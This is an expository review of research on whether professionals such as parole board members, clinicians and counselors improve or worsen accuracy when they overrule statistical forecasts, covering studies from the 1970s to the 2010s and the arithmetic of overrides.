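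The larger study, *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), followed 4,800 patients consecutively admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital in the United States, after staff had rated them on most of the measures that earlier researchers had found useful. Many of the measures were related to later suicides and attempts, but every method tested failed to identify the particular patients who would attempt or die by suicide. Neither this study nor the Wisconsin comparisons gave clinicians a forecast to accept or reject.

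## Parole board members given different forecasts for the same prisoner

Giving professionals different forecasts for the same case can show whether they follow the forecast. The 1986 trial of computer diagnosis could not show this about doctors. One of the few early studies to vary the forecast concerned parole, the early release of prisoners under supervision. In June 1971, at a national meeting of parole boards in Washington, Peter Hoffman and H. M. Goldstein gave board members identical cases with different forecasts of how the prisoner would do after release.

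Much like Melton's counselors, board members read a file, often after somebody has interviewed the prisoner, and judge how he will do over the next year or two. They also decide how many more months he spends in prison.

The workshop was part of a project that the United States Board of Parole, which dealt with federal prisoners, ran with a research group at the National Council on Crime and Delinquency. Critics were accusing the board of secrecy and arbitrary decisions. Few parole officials wanted forecasts, according to *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, the project's 1974 summary by Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues. When 12 federal and 57 state representatives rated the importance of 101 factors in granting parole, a statistical prediction ranked 68th with the federal group and 70th with the state group.

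### How a base expectancy score works

The forecast in the workshop was a base expectancy score, the percentage of similar past prisoners who completed parole without serious trouble. Wenk (1979), in *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index*, traces the name to researchers who wanted a figure for how well a group should be expected to do, as a base for further studies. Illinois had added a table based on Burgess's work to its parole system in 1933, but few boards had used such tables to decide individual cases.

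To get a prisoner's score on a form developed in California, a clerk first adds up points:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| No arrests for five years or more | 16 |
| No history of opiate use | 13 |
| No criminal record in the family | 8 |
| Present offence is neither bad cheques nor burglary | 13 |
| Age on entering prison | 0.6 for each year |
| Added for everyone | 21 |
| Each alias | −3 |
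| Each earlier imprisonment | −5 |

Suppose a man of 27 with no aliases or earlier imprisonments meets every condition except the first. He gets 13 + 8 + 13 + 16 + 21 = 71 points. Of past prisoners with 63 to 72 points, 64 per cent had a favourable outcome after two years, so his base expectancy score is 64 per cent. If he had used two aliases and been in prison three times before, he would have 50 points and a score of 53 per cent. The points had a correlation of 0.31 with outcomes in a sample of federal parolees, about the same as in California.

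### One prisoner, several scores

Hoffman and Goldstein randomly divided the participants into six groups of five to eight people. Every group read summaries of the same cases and decided how many months each prisoner should be held before release. For a given case, some groups saw a base expectancy score and others saw none. The scores differed between groups, but the participants did not know this. The researchers described the scores as extremely reliable.

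With invented numbers, the results for one prisoner might look like this:

| Group | Score shown | Average months held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 14 |
| 2 | none | 16 |
| 3 | 30% | 18 |
| 4 | 50% | 17 |
| 5 | 70% | 12 |
| 6 | 90% | 13 |

If the groups were large, only the score could explain a steady fall in months.

In the real workshop, higher scores went with shorter holding times in five of the seven cases. This is weak evidence, because five or more of the seven cases would go that way about 23 per cent of the time even if the scores had no influence. Hoffman and Goldstein urged caution because each correlation rests on only three or four group averages. In the invented example, the correlation between the score and the months held is −0.88, but with four averages it would have to be beyond −0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If one of six people in the last group had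 chosen 36 months instead of 12, that group's average would rise from 13 to 17 and the correlation would weaken to −0.38.

The members' own estimates of the same prisoner's chances spanned 41 percentage points on average, as if one member had said 30% and another 71%. With a gap that wide, at least one of them must have been wrong by 20 points or more. Seeing a score did not bring the members' decisions closer together.

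Most participants nevertheless called the score only marginally helpful. They may have been right, because the shifts in months could have been small compared with the differences between members. But they were also in a poor position to judge, because a member who saw a score of 70 per cent and chose 12 months could not know that he would have chosen 18 months if the score had been 30 per cent.

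The researchers had invented the scores, so any effect on decisions came from members' trust in the scores, not from real information about the prisoners. Giving the scores some weight was reasonable, because members had been told that the scores were extremely reliable. The workshop therefore did not test whether members deferred too much, unlike later experiments that used deliberately wrong advice. An invented score may also have less influence than a real one, because a real score usually agrees with the rest of the file.

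### The federal board tries a forecast on real cases

*The Operational Use of an Experience Table* (National Council on Crime and Delinquency, 1973) describes a field test that the researchers ran after the workshop, using a forecast for federal prisoners who were actually applying for parole. The board had first rejected the California form because its members distrusted a forecast made from so few facts and objected that it ignored a prisoner's behavior in prison and plans for release.

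The researchers therefore prepared a new table with 20 items, including behaviour in prison and whether the man planned to live with his wife or children. Each favourable fact counted one point, as in Burgess's method. They chose this method because, according to a draft report by the National Council on Crime and Delinquency on building such tables, more elaborate weightings fitted the original cases better but often lost more of their accuracy on new ones. The table gave a man with 0 points a 9 per cent chance of a favourable outcome, a man with 11 points 67 per cent, and anyone with 17 or more 98 per cent. It was based on the records of only 315 parolees. The researchers used 255 of them to pick the items and the other 60 to discard items that failed, which left no unused cases for a proper cross-validation.

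From November 1971 to June 1972, the last digit of a prisoner's identification number determined what the board members found in his file. Some files had the table's forecast and a form asking members to adjust it to their own impression. Others had a form asking for the members' own estimate, without a forecast. A third set had neither, and a fourth, added in March, had the forecast without a form. The forecasts were real, and no two members got different forecasts for the same prisoner, so the test could measure the effect of having a forecast but not the effect of a higher or lower one.

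Members' estimates differed from the table's forecast by an average of 17 percentage points when they could not see it and 12 when they could, a fall of 28 per cent. That is close to the weight of advice of 0.27 in Yaniv's experiment with students, but the two are only loosely comparable because nobody recorded what these members thought before they saw the forecast. The wording of the form may also have narrowed the gap, since it asked members to start from the forecast and adjust it.

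Members' estimates were more pessimistic than the table's forecasts. The forecasts averaged 70 to 71 per cent, while the estimates averaged about 61 per cent whether or not members had seen the table. Members were also more willing to lower an estimate than to raise one. The published averages imply that seeing the forecast narrowed the gap by about a fifth when members' estimates were below it and by about three fifths when they were above it. Members may have accepted unfavourable forecasts more readily because a board hears about it when a man it releases commits another crime, but never learns that a man it kept in prison would have stayed out of trouble.

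The National Council concluded that board members were more pessimistic than experience warranted. That conclusion assumes the table was right, since nobody yet knew how these prisoners would do on parole. The table may have overestimated their chances, because the researchers had built it from men whom earlier boards had chosen to release and then used it for everyone who applied. If those boards had any skill at spotting bad risks, applicants as a whole would do worse than past parolees with the same number of points.

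The forecast's effect on decisions was less clear than its effect on estimates. The months in this table are the time until release or the next review, and immediate parole counts as zero.

| What the members had | Cases | Correlation between the table's score and months held | Average months held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and form | 575 | −0.30 | 9.2 |
| Form asking for their own estimate | 477 | −0.29 | 8.5 |
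| Neither | 956 | −0.18 | 7.3 |
| Forecast only | 173 | −0.35 | 8.5 |

Members with the forecast held low-scoring prisoners longer, relative to high-scoring ones, than members who had neither the forecast nor a form for writing down their own estimate. But members who had only the form did so to almost the same degree. Much of the change may therefore have come from making members think about risk, which does not require a forecast.

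Thinking about risk also led members to keep men in prison longer, by more than a month on average in all three groups, even though the forecasts were mostly more favourable than the members' own estimates. Only the men who were the best risks, with 17 points or more, got slightly shorter times when members saw the forecast.

As in the workshop, the forecast did not make members agree on what to do. Pairs who had both seen it gave estimates of a prisoner's chances about 13 points apart, compared with 16 points for pairs who had not. But pairs split their votes in 21 per cent of cases with the forecast and form, and in 16 or 17 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Members can agree about a prisoner's chances and still disagree about how long he should serve for his crime.

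Clerks who did not know about the project, many of them covering for colleagues over Christmas, processed 272 cases without the assigned papers. The researchers moved these cases into the group with neither forecast nor form. The moved cases had similar scores and holding times to the rest, which makes a serious bias unlikely. The researchers also planned to compare the accuracy of the members alone, the table alone, and the members with the table once the outcomes were known, which would have turned the field test into an override study.

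### Guidelines that allowed departures

In October 1972, the federal board gave forecasts a formal role in its decisions through a pilot project in five prisons in the Northeast. By the end of 1973, it was using the system for all federal parole cases. The board's examiners looked up each prisoner in a grid, with the seriousness of his crime on one side and his forecast on the other. Each cell gave the range of months that such prisoners usually served. The researchers had started from the board's decisions over the previous two years to set these ranges.

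Hoffman (1975), who had moved from the workshop to the board's research unit, explains the system in *Federal Parole Guidelines*. The forecast was now a "salient factor score" from 0 to 11, based on nine facts such as earlier convictions and employment. An adult car thief with a score of 9 or more would usually serve 12 to 16 months, and an extortionist with a score of 3 or less 55 to 65 months. Examiners could override the score or go outside the range if they gave their reasons in writing.

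The new forecast had passed a proper cross-validation, in which the researchers built it on 902 prisoners released in 1970 and tested it on another 1,581. In the test group, 55 per cent of those with scores of 0 to 3 stayed out of serious trouble for two years, compared with 91 per cent of those with scores of 9 to 11. But because more than half succeeded even in the lowest-scoring group, anyone who used the score to predict success or failure for each man would have had to predict success every time. The score was more useful for deciding how cautious to be than for picking out the men who would fail.

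In the first half of 1975, examiners went outside the guidelines in 16.2 per cent of 5,993 first hearings, setting a shorter time in 8.7 per cent and a longer one in 7.5 per cent. This is the largest count from these decades of professionals departing from a system that included a forecast, but it doesn't measure how often they rejected the forecast itself. Some examiners wrote that a prisoner was a better or poorer risk than his score indicated, while others cited the details of the crime, bad conduct in prison or a serious illness. Hoffman does not say how many gave each reason. An examiner who doubted a score could also stay within the guidelines and choose the top or bottom of the range.

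Hoffman also didn't report what happened to the prisoners whose examiners departed from the guidelines, so the figures can't show whether the departures were wise. Even with the outcomes, a decision to hold a man longer would have been hard to judge, because the extra time in prison could have changed how he behaved afterwards.

### Board members' predictions and what parolees did

*Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) is a study of Pennsylvania's parole board. Between October 1977 and May 1978, one of the board's five members interviewed each of 1,035 prisoners and immediately afterwards filled in a questionnaire, rating such things as the risk of another crime and how well the prisoner would respond to supervision. The researchers then followed 838 of the prisoners for a year after their release. The board members had no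 statistical forecast, so this was a separate-prediction study.

Within that year, courts convicted 10.5 per cent of the parolees of a new crime. The board classed 25.5 per cent as failures, mostly because it had sent them back to prison or because they had disappeared. The members' ratings were almost unrelated to these outcomes. Carroll and colleagues compared seven judgements, including the recommendations of prison staff, with four outcomes, and the largest correlation was 0.06, which accounts for less than half of 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The members did slightly better at predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among the 88 men convicted of new crimes, those they had rated as more likely to be violent tended to commit more serious ones.

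A formula based on the type of crime, the number of earlier convictions and minor misconduct in prison did slightly better; its correlation with failure was 0.22. Carroll and colleagues report no cross-validation, so some of that correlation is probably a chance fit. The formula was also correct no more often than a prediction that everyone would succeed. The federal salient factor score is stronger evidence for statistical prediction, because its correlation with outcomes was about 0.3 even in new cases.

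The comparison is somewhat unfair to the board members, because the study left out 34 per cent of the men they had rated poor or very poor prospects for supervision, but only 10 per cent of the others. Many of the low-rated men were left out because they never got parole in Pennsylvania. If the missing men would mostly have failed, the members were better judges than the correlations suggest. But two thirds of the men with poor ratings were released, and they failed about as often as the rest. Close supervision could have prevented some of their failures, although Carroll and colleagues found little evidence that programmes for parolees worked that well.

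Their more specific explanation is that members relied too much on behaviour in prison. Prisoners who broke the rules inside tended to break the rules of parole, such as the requirement to report to an officer, but they were no more likely to be convicted of new crimes. So a member who assumed that a quarrelsome prisoner was dangerous would often be wrong. The members also usually spent only 5 to 10 minutes reading a file. Wenk describes an older separate-prediction study in which the judges knew the men much better. Four prisoners in Illinois guessed how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. Two of them did slightly better than a Burgess-type score, and one did considerably worse.

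The Pennsylvania ratings don't show whether board members were too optimistic. Members rated more than 85 per cent of applicants favourably, and about a quarter of those released failed. But members chose from labels such as "low" and "moderate" risk, not percentages, and the researchers counted most moderate ratings as favourable. A member who called a man a moderate risk may have meant that he had one chance in four of failing.

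The members did respond to other people's forecasts. Before an interview, a case analyst employed by the parole board summarised the file and recommended release or refusal, and the five members agreed with this recommendation in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. Most of that agreement could have come from reading the same file. But in an experiment published in 1980, Carroll added or removed a case analyst's statement that a prisoner was a good or poor risk, keeping the rest of the case the same. The statement changed both the interviewers' estimates of risk and their recommendations. This experiment also varied the forecast, although the forecast came from a person, and it makes the workshop's shaky result easier to believe.

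Pennsylvania adopted its own guidelines in 1979 and revised them in 1981. The board ranked conduct in prison first and the forecast of behaviour on parole second, even though conduct had not predicted new crimes. It did so because Pennsylvania's prisons could not shorten a sentence for good behaviour, and prison staff depended on the board to reward prisoners who kept the rules and refuse parole to those who did not. A member who kept a low-risk man in prison for fighting might still have accepted that he was unlikely to commit another crime.

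## When overruling a forecast improves accuracy

Federal parole examiners went outside their guidelines in about one hearing in six, but the published figures don't show how those prisoners did on parole. For yes-or-no forecasts, checking whether overrides helped takes only a short sum. The number of correct predictions changes by

number of reversals − 2 × number of reversals in which the formula was right

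The counselor near the start reversed 20 forecasts, 12 of which were correct, so she made 4 fewer correct predictions than the formula. She would have broken even if 10 of the 20 had been correct. This calculation doesn't depend on the formula's overall accuracy, but that accuracy limits how many mistakes she can correct. If the formula is right about 90 students in 100, she has only 10 mistakes to find.

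### How good a reason has to be

Suppose a formula gives each of 1,000 students a 70 per cent chance of passing, and 700 of them do pass. A counselor interviews them all beforehand. She judges 20 per cent of those who will pass to be unmotivated, and 40 per cent of those who will fail. Her judgment is informative, because it is twice as common among the students who fail. But she judges 140 students who pass to be unmotivated and only 120 who fail, so if she predicts failure for all 260, she makes 20 more mistakes than the formula.

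For her reversals to pay, the warning sign would have to be more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as common among the students who fail. The requirement rises steeply as the formula's forecast gets firmer:

| Chance that the formula is right about this case | How many times as common the sign must be when the formula is wrong |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

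A broken leg meets even the last of these requirements. An impression from an interview probably meets the first one or two at best.

The counselor could use her impression without reversing any forecasts. Of the 260 students she finds unmotivated, 54 per cent pass, so she would be right to lower their forecast from 70 to 54 per cent. Goldberg's psychologists couldn't make this kind of adjustment because the rule they saw gave only two answers. Some of them may have known something useful and still become less accurate by acting on it.

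Adjusting a forecast of a quantity, such as a grade average, improves accuracy if the adjustment is in the right direction and less than twice the formula's error. If the formula forecasts 2.4 and the student earns 2.0, any forecast between 1.6 and 2.4 is an improvement. A counselor who adjusts up or down at random makes the forecasts worse on average, but small adjustments do little harm. If the formula's typical error is 0.5 (the square root of its average squared error), random adjustments of 0.2 raise it to 0.54, and adjustments of 0.5 raise it to 0.71.

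### What separate predictions imply about overrides

Grove and Meehl apply the same arithmetic to separate-prediction studies. The professional and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If professionals were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall. They rarely do, so Grove and Meehl conclude that professionals tend to be wrong when they think they have found a broken-leg exception.

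In one tally of 136 studies, a formula counted as the winner if its lead over the professionals was at least as large as 60 per cent correct against 50. If a formula and a professional with those scores disagreed in 30 cases out of 100, the formula would be right in 20 of them and the professional in 10. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right in 15, so replacing the formula's answer with the professional's would not change accuracy on average.

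These disagreements were not overrides, though. Grove and Meehl also concede that most of them may come from professionals weighing the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and that these mistakes could hide a smaller number of sound exceptions. Suppose a counselor disagrees with the formula about 30 students. For 5 of them, she has noticed a rare and important fact, and she is right about 4. For the other 25, she has only weighed the grades and test scores differently, and she is right about 8. Overall, she is right about 12 students and the formula is right about 18. If she had departed from the formula only for the first 5, she would have been right about 21, which is 3 more than the formula.

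Advice never to make exceptions could therefore backfire if she gave up the 5 and kept weighing the other cases badly. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching professionals that the formula usually does better, and that they should overrule it only for very clear reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice.

Goldberg's judges and Melton's counselors did worse than the formula, even though they were shown its answer and could have accepted it in all the ordinary cases. Seeing the answer should have helped them overrule the formula only in exceptional cases.

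### What the reviews found

In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and sorted them by how people collected information as well as how they combined it. He thought earlier reviewers had considered only how people combined it. An interviewer collects information clinically, and a written test collects it mechanically. Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, reprints the results for six methods, as percentages showing how often each did significantly better or worse than the method researchers compared it with.

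| Source of the information | What combined it | Comparisons | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews or observation | Person | 8 | 0% | 50% |
| Interviews or observation | Formula | 12 | 8% | 16% |
| Tests or records | Person | 12 | 0% | 25% |
| Tests or records | Formula | 32 | 31% | 0% |
| Both | Person | 24 | 0% | 37% |
| Both | Formula | 10 | 60% | 0% |

In 44 comparisons, a person who combined the information never did significantly better than a formula. The best results came from formulas that used both kinds of information, though there were only 10 comparisons of this kind. What professionals notice in an interview may therefore be useful if a formula sets its weight.

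Sawyer also considered professionals whose information included a mechanical prediction, the category relevant to overrides. They predicted less accurately than a formula that used both kinds of information. The table Pederson reprints has no row for these professionals, so it doesn't show how many studies the finding is based on.

Overruling a forecast probably seldom improved accuracy. Dawes and colleagues cite Sawyer's finding alongside Goldberg's study and the baseball experiment, and say that the number of contexts studied is unfortunately small. Dawes and the same two colleagues had concluded in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who can modify a formula's conclusions find too many exceptions, though they admitted that the research was limited. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it comes from a few small override studies, one of which tested baseball fans.

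The later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are much larger, but they mostly compare predictions that professionals and formulas made separately. The 136 studies in Grove's tally, which he and four colleagues reported in full in 2000, contain 617 comparisons of a professional with a formula. One of his main aims was to find areas in which professionals do better, since overruling a formula might improve accuracy there. But the eight studies that favoured the professionals had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these eight results to chance and to the extra information that professionals usually had.

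A 2006 meta-analysis limited to mental health practitioners covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 separate results, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. This advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. The average doesn't show which of a formula's predictions a psychologist should reject.

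### Why people find too many exceptions

Professionals who overrule a formula often never learn whether they were right. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses by looking into their clients' lives years later, and whether the ones who check also keep records, so that they don't remember their predictions as better than they were.

Professionals are likely to remember their successful overrides more readily than their failed ones. Grove and Meehl quote an old remark that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". They think professionals dwell on the formula's errors that an override would have corrected, and overlook the correct forecasts that the same policy would have made wrong. A doctor who once saved a patient by rejecting a computer's diagnosis is more likely to tell colleagues about that case than about the time he rejected a correct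 one.

Overconfidence could lead professionals to override a formula that is more accurate than they are. A doctor who wrongly believes he is right 85 per cent of the time sees no reason to defer to a formula that is right 77 per cent of the time. Sieck and Arkes (2005) set out to test this explanation in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. In an earlier study, financial analysts who were more confident in their forecasting had relied less on a statistical aid. But confidence might go along with something else, such as a dislike of statistics, so Sieck and Arkes tried to lower people's confidence and see whether they used a formula more.

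Their three experiments also studied overrides, but with students and other volunteers instead of professionals. Each participant played a new attorney guessing whether a potential juror thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their own lives. The jurors were real people from a national survey. Participants saw five facts about each juror, such as age, political party and how often they attended religious services. After every guess, participants estimated the chance that it was correct.

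The researchers had fitted an equation to 286 people from the survey. It was right for about 77 per cent of them and, in cross-validation, for about 74 per cent of 184 others. Participants could click a button to see the equation's answer for a juror. The researchers told them the 77 per cent figure, warned that it might be a little lower for new people, and said they could follow the equation every time or ignore it.

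In the first experiment, students with the button were right about 65 per cent of the jurors in the final test, compared with 61 or 62 per cent for students without it. They would have done much better by always giving the equation's answer, but they looked at it for only 30 to 43 per cent of the jurors. After the test, they estimated how often they had been right when they went against the equation. One group said 61 per cent and the other 49. In fact both had been right about a quarter of the time. A student who differed from the equation on 12 of the 60 jurors would thus have corrected about 3 mistakes and made about 9. (Some of these differences were not overrides in the strict sense, since a student who hadn't clicked the button had not seen the forecast.)

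One participant described using the equation to check a guess and added: "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling."

### Feedback that changed how people used the equation

Overconfidence was hard to reduce. In the first experiment, half the students learned each juror's real opinion during 120 practice cases, but this made them neither more accurate nor less overconfident in the test. Goldberg's psychologists had also gained little from learning the answer to each case.

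The second experiment used 148 paid volunteers. After practice, some saw a chart comparing their average confidence with the percentage they had got right, with separate results for the jurors on whom they had disagreed with the equation. The chart had no detectable effect. Others had to pause during practice and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They were no less overconfident in the test, but they looked at the equation for about 44 per cent of the jurors, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Sieck and Arkes suspect that the question led people to look at the equation more during practice and so become familiar with it.

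The third experiment, with 75 students, made the chart harder to ignore. Students in one group had to enter their average confidence and percentage correct from memory, then say how much they should raise or lower their confidence. They had to get this right before they could continue to the equation.

| Final test, third experiment | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
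| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Believed they were right when they differed from the equation | 61% | 54% |
| Were right when they differed from it | about 25% | about 20% |

The feedback group differed from the equation on about 8 of the 60 jurors, compared with 13 for the other group, and got two or three more answers right. This is good evidence that people rely more on a formula once they have seen their own record. It is weaker evidence that lower confidence was the reason, since the two groups were equally confident in the test. In a separate check without an equation, Sieck and Arkes found that the feedback lowered confidence by only 3.5 percentage points. They point out that students who looked at the equation also saw its stated chance of being right, which averaged about 75 per cent and could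 have raised their confidence again.

Even after the feedback, the students thought they were right in about half of the cases where they went against the equation. They had learned that they were worse judges than they had believed, but not that they were bad at spotting the equation's mistakes.

The feedback that worked summarised many judgements, as did the accuracy reports that seem to have helped British surgeons in the 1980s. Asking people to try harder may not help. Sieck and Arkes mention that participants in the baseball experiment who had a stronger incentive to do well used the rule less.

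Professionals also ignore formulas for reasons that feedback on their accuracy may not change. Auditors may feel that rating a company's bonds is their job and that leaving it to an equation would neglect their duty. In one study that Sieck and Arkes cite, only 2 of 91 auditors used such an equation consistently. In another, emergency doctors had to use a formula for detecting heart disease during a research project. Once it became optional, they used it for 2.8 per cent of patients, so they were mostly ignoring the formula rather than consulting it and making too many exceptions.

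### Overrides that lower accuracy for a good reason

Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose 100 patients with abdominal pain each have a 20 per cent chance of appendicitis, and a program names the more likely diagnosis. Its answer is "not appendicitis" for all of them, which is right 80 times. A surgeon who overrules it every time and operates is right only 20 times. If missing a case does nine times as much harm as a needless operation, the program's 20 missed cases do 180 units of harm, and the surgeon's 80 needless operations do 80. The patients are then better off with the surgeon's overrides, even though the diagnoses are much less accurate.

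Given these harms, the surgeon should operate whenever the chance of appendicitis is above 1 in 10. Many differences between doctors and formulas may come from where each sets this kind of cut-off. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors largely to how much evidence each requires before calling a patient ill. Whether the rule or the doctor is better for a given disease then depends on how much a correct diagnosis helps and how much harm a false alarm does.

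Scoring overrides only on accuracy can make caution look like bad judgement. Having the formula report a probability avoids this, because a surgeon can accept an estimate of 20 per cent and still operate without overruling it.

Overrides that increase one kind of error without reducing the other aren't worthwhile, however harmful each kind is. In Leli and Filskov's experiment, experienced psychologists using the formula missed more cases of brain damage than the formula alone and gave no fewer false alarms. The extra misses could be due to chance, but not to caution about false alarms.

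### Holt's objection

The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1970 that comparisons between clinicians and formulas had been unfair to clinicians. A statistician collects test scores and uses a first group of people to work out how much weight each score deserves before making the predictions that count. Clinicians usually have to predict without such a trial run. According to Pederson, Holt wanted clinicians to choose what to measure, make predictions for a first group, study which were right and wrong, and be compared with the formula only after repeating this on a second group. He also argued that the formula always involved clinical judgement, because people had to decide which outcome to predict and which facts might predict it.

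Holt's critics replied that a clinician who learns from group results in this way is doing essentially what the statistician does. That is fair, but it doesn't answer his complaint that clinicians should have the same chance to learn. Goldberg's training experiment answers it better, because the judges were still less accurate than the rule after long practice with feedback. But Holt's clinicians, unlike Goldberg's judges, would also have chosen which facts to use.

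Holt also found faults in Sawyer's review. Some of the formulas had not passed cross-validation, some of the "clinicians" hardly deserved the name, and many studies were too small to detect a real difference. Pederson's summary of research on choosing managers suggests that cross-validation matters. In one study, a statistical combination of test scores and ratings correlated 0.62 with managers' later advancement, compared with 0.37 for the assessors' overall judgement, but nobody had cross-validated the formula. In a telephone company study of nearly 6,000 people, the correlations were only 0.46 for a statistical combination and 0.44 for the assessors.

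In his own experiment, a separate-prediction study of two groups of 54 Canadian public servants, Pederson used test scores and assessors' ratings to fit a formula predicting how supervisors would later rate each person's decision making. The formula's predictions correlated 0.37 and 0.39 with the supervisors' ratings in the groups used to fit it, but 0.14 and 0.21 in cross-validation. A professional who overruled a formula like that would have given up little accuracy.

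But these faults don't account for the professionals' failure to beat the formulas in the best studies. Sarbin's equation and Goldberg's rule were both tested on new cases, and a small study could hide a formula's advantage as easily as a clinician's.

A more recent defence is that the experiments took place in the wrong setting. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, points out that many of them tested single decisions in the laboratory, and he thinks this partly explains why attempts to bring formulas into clinics have generally failed. The description fits Goldberg's study and most of the override studies, but not the Leeds surgeons or the Pennsylvania parole board, who were judging real patients and prisoners at work. In ordinary practice, however, a doctor can revise a first opinion as the illness develops.

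### What the professional knows and the formula doesn't

Grove and Meehl think the standard reply to the broken-leg example, that such cases are too rare to matter, is inadequate because there may be many different rare facts. If 50 unrelated facts each apply to 1 person in 500, almost 10 per cent of people have at least one of them. A professional who recognises such facts could therefore be useful quite often, but it is difficult to know which facts are decisive. Grove and Meehl say that life insurers rely on a doctor to examine the applicant, but follow the actuarial figures when these strongly contradict the doctor's recommendation.

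In business forecasting, another way to use inside knowledge is to average the manager's forecast with the model's. A 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch, which Dawes and colleagues discuss, found that managers had information that statistical models lacked, and recommended "50% model and 50% manager". Averaging applies the manager's judgment to every forecast, so managers don't have to decide when to make an exception.

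Averaging the manager's forecast with the model's can beat the model alone if their errors are different enough. Suppose the model is typically off by 10 units and the manager by 12. If their errors correlate 0.5, the average is typically off by about 9.5, better than either alone. If their errors correlate 0.8, because the manager relies mostly on the same facts as the model, the average is off by about 10.4, and the company would do better to use the model alone.

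Dawes and colleagues would prefer to put the manager's knowledge into the model. They describe a separate-prediction study from 1972 in which pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The pathologists rated each biopsy on nine features, then rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest one. The pathologists had noticed useful information in the biopsies but could not combine it well.

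### Formulas in a new place

Professionals often object that a formula from another clinic won't suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl expect some loss of accuracy but doubt that it matters. They argue that a formula 20 per cent more accurate than clinicians in several places could lose 10 per cent in a new one and still be ahead, unless the patients there are very unusual. Clinicians also move between places, and bring habits that nobody has tested in the new setting.

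They wrote that they knew of no evidence that moving a formula to a new setting could eliminate its advantage, but there was already some from medicine. The Leeds program's lead over doctors disappeared in the same hospital's emergency department, and doctors at three Scottish hospitals did better than two such programs. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the Scottish doctors may have learned something from seeing the patients that the programs didn't use. The change of setting and the extra information may both explain the results, and either would have given a local doctor reason to depart from the program.

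If the problem is the new population, the doctor's reason for overruling the program applies to every patient, so changing the program would deal with the problem more consistently than a doctor's adjustments. Dawes and colleagues give an example from 82 American law schools, where researchers used college grades and an admission test to predict students' results over three years. Weights fitted to one school's recent students reflect chance as well as real local differences. Moving each school's weights partway toward the average for all schools generally gave better predictions than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights.

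A clinic could test a borrowed formula on its own cases. Grove and Meehl think that a trainee or a clerk could count the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The same clerk could record the reason for each override and whether it turned out to be right, to learn which reasons justify overruling the formula. If a certain reason for overruling a yes-or-no formula is right 60 per cent of the time, it takes about 200 such overrides to have a good chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. A counselor who overrules the formula for that reason 10 times a year would need 20 years to reach that number, while 20 such counselors who pooled their records would need one year.

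## Whether professionals follow a forecast that is wrong

A clinic that records its staff's overrides can learn how often they were wrong to reject a forecast, but much less about how often they were wrong to accept one. The early override studies could hardly detect this over-deference, because the rule usually beat the judge, so following it looked wise.

Suppose a psychologist classifies 100 patients, first alone and then with a rule's answers in front of her:

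| | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist right on her own | 50 | 12 |
| Psychologist wrong on her own | 20 | 18 |

On her own, she is right about 62 patients. If she then copies the rule every time, she is right about 70. A study that reports only her accuracy will show this improvement but not the 12 correct judgements she gave up. She may have had good reasons for some of those judgements, such as a striking entry in the case history, and guessed the rest.

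To find the judgements that psychologists abandoned for the rule's answer, a researcher has to record each psychologist's answer before showing the rule's, or give the same patients to psychologists who don't see the rule. The researcher also has to know which forecasts were wrong, which was impossible with the 1971 parole scores because they were invented.

If a formula gives a student a 40 per cent chance of passing and she passes, the forecast can still be right, because 40 in 100 such students should pass. The forecast is wrong if 70 in 100 students like her pass. A mistyped test score could cause an error like this. Diagnoses are simpler to judge, because the patient either has appendicitis or doesn't.

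### People who have watched a formula make mistakes

The experiments that reopened the subject began with the opposite worry, that people reject good formulas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with visitors to a university laboratory and online volunteers, none chosen for professional experience. In one, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

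Some participants first made practice predictions for 15 students and saw how far off they were. Others saw the model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They had to make a single choice for all ten, so the study did not test whether people override individual forecasts.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five experiments, the model outperformed 83 per cent of the people who saw both its results and their own. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was between 3.0 and 3.2 among people who hadn't seen its results and between 2.5 and 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own predictions hardly changed after they saw their own,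 larger errors.

It was reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the model, because its practice predictions missed by 23 percentile points on average. If the students' ranks were spread evenly, guessing the middle every time would have missed by about 25. But the participants' own predictions missed by about 27, so they had even more reason to lose confidence in themselves. When the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, the model's errors were about half the size of the participants', yet seeing its results still made people less willing to use it.

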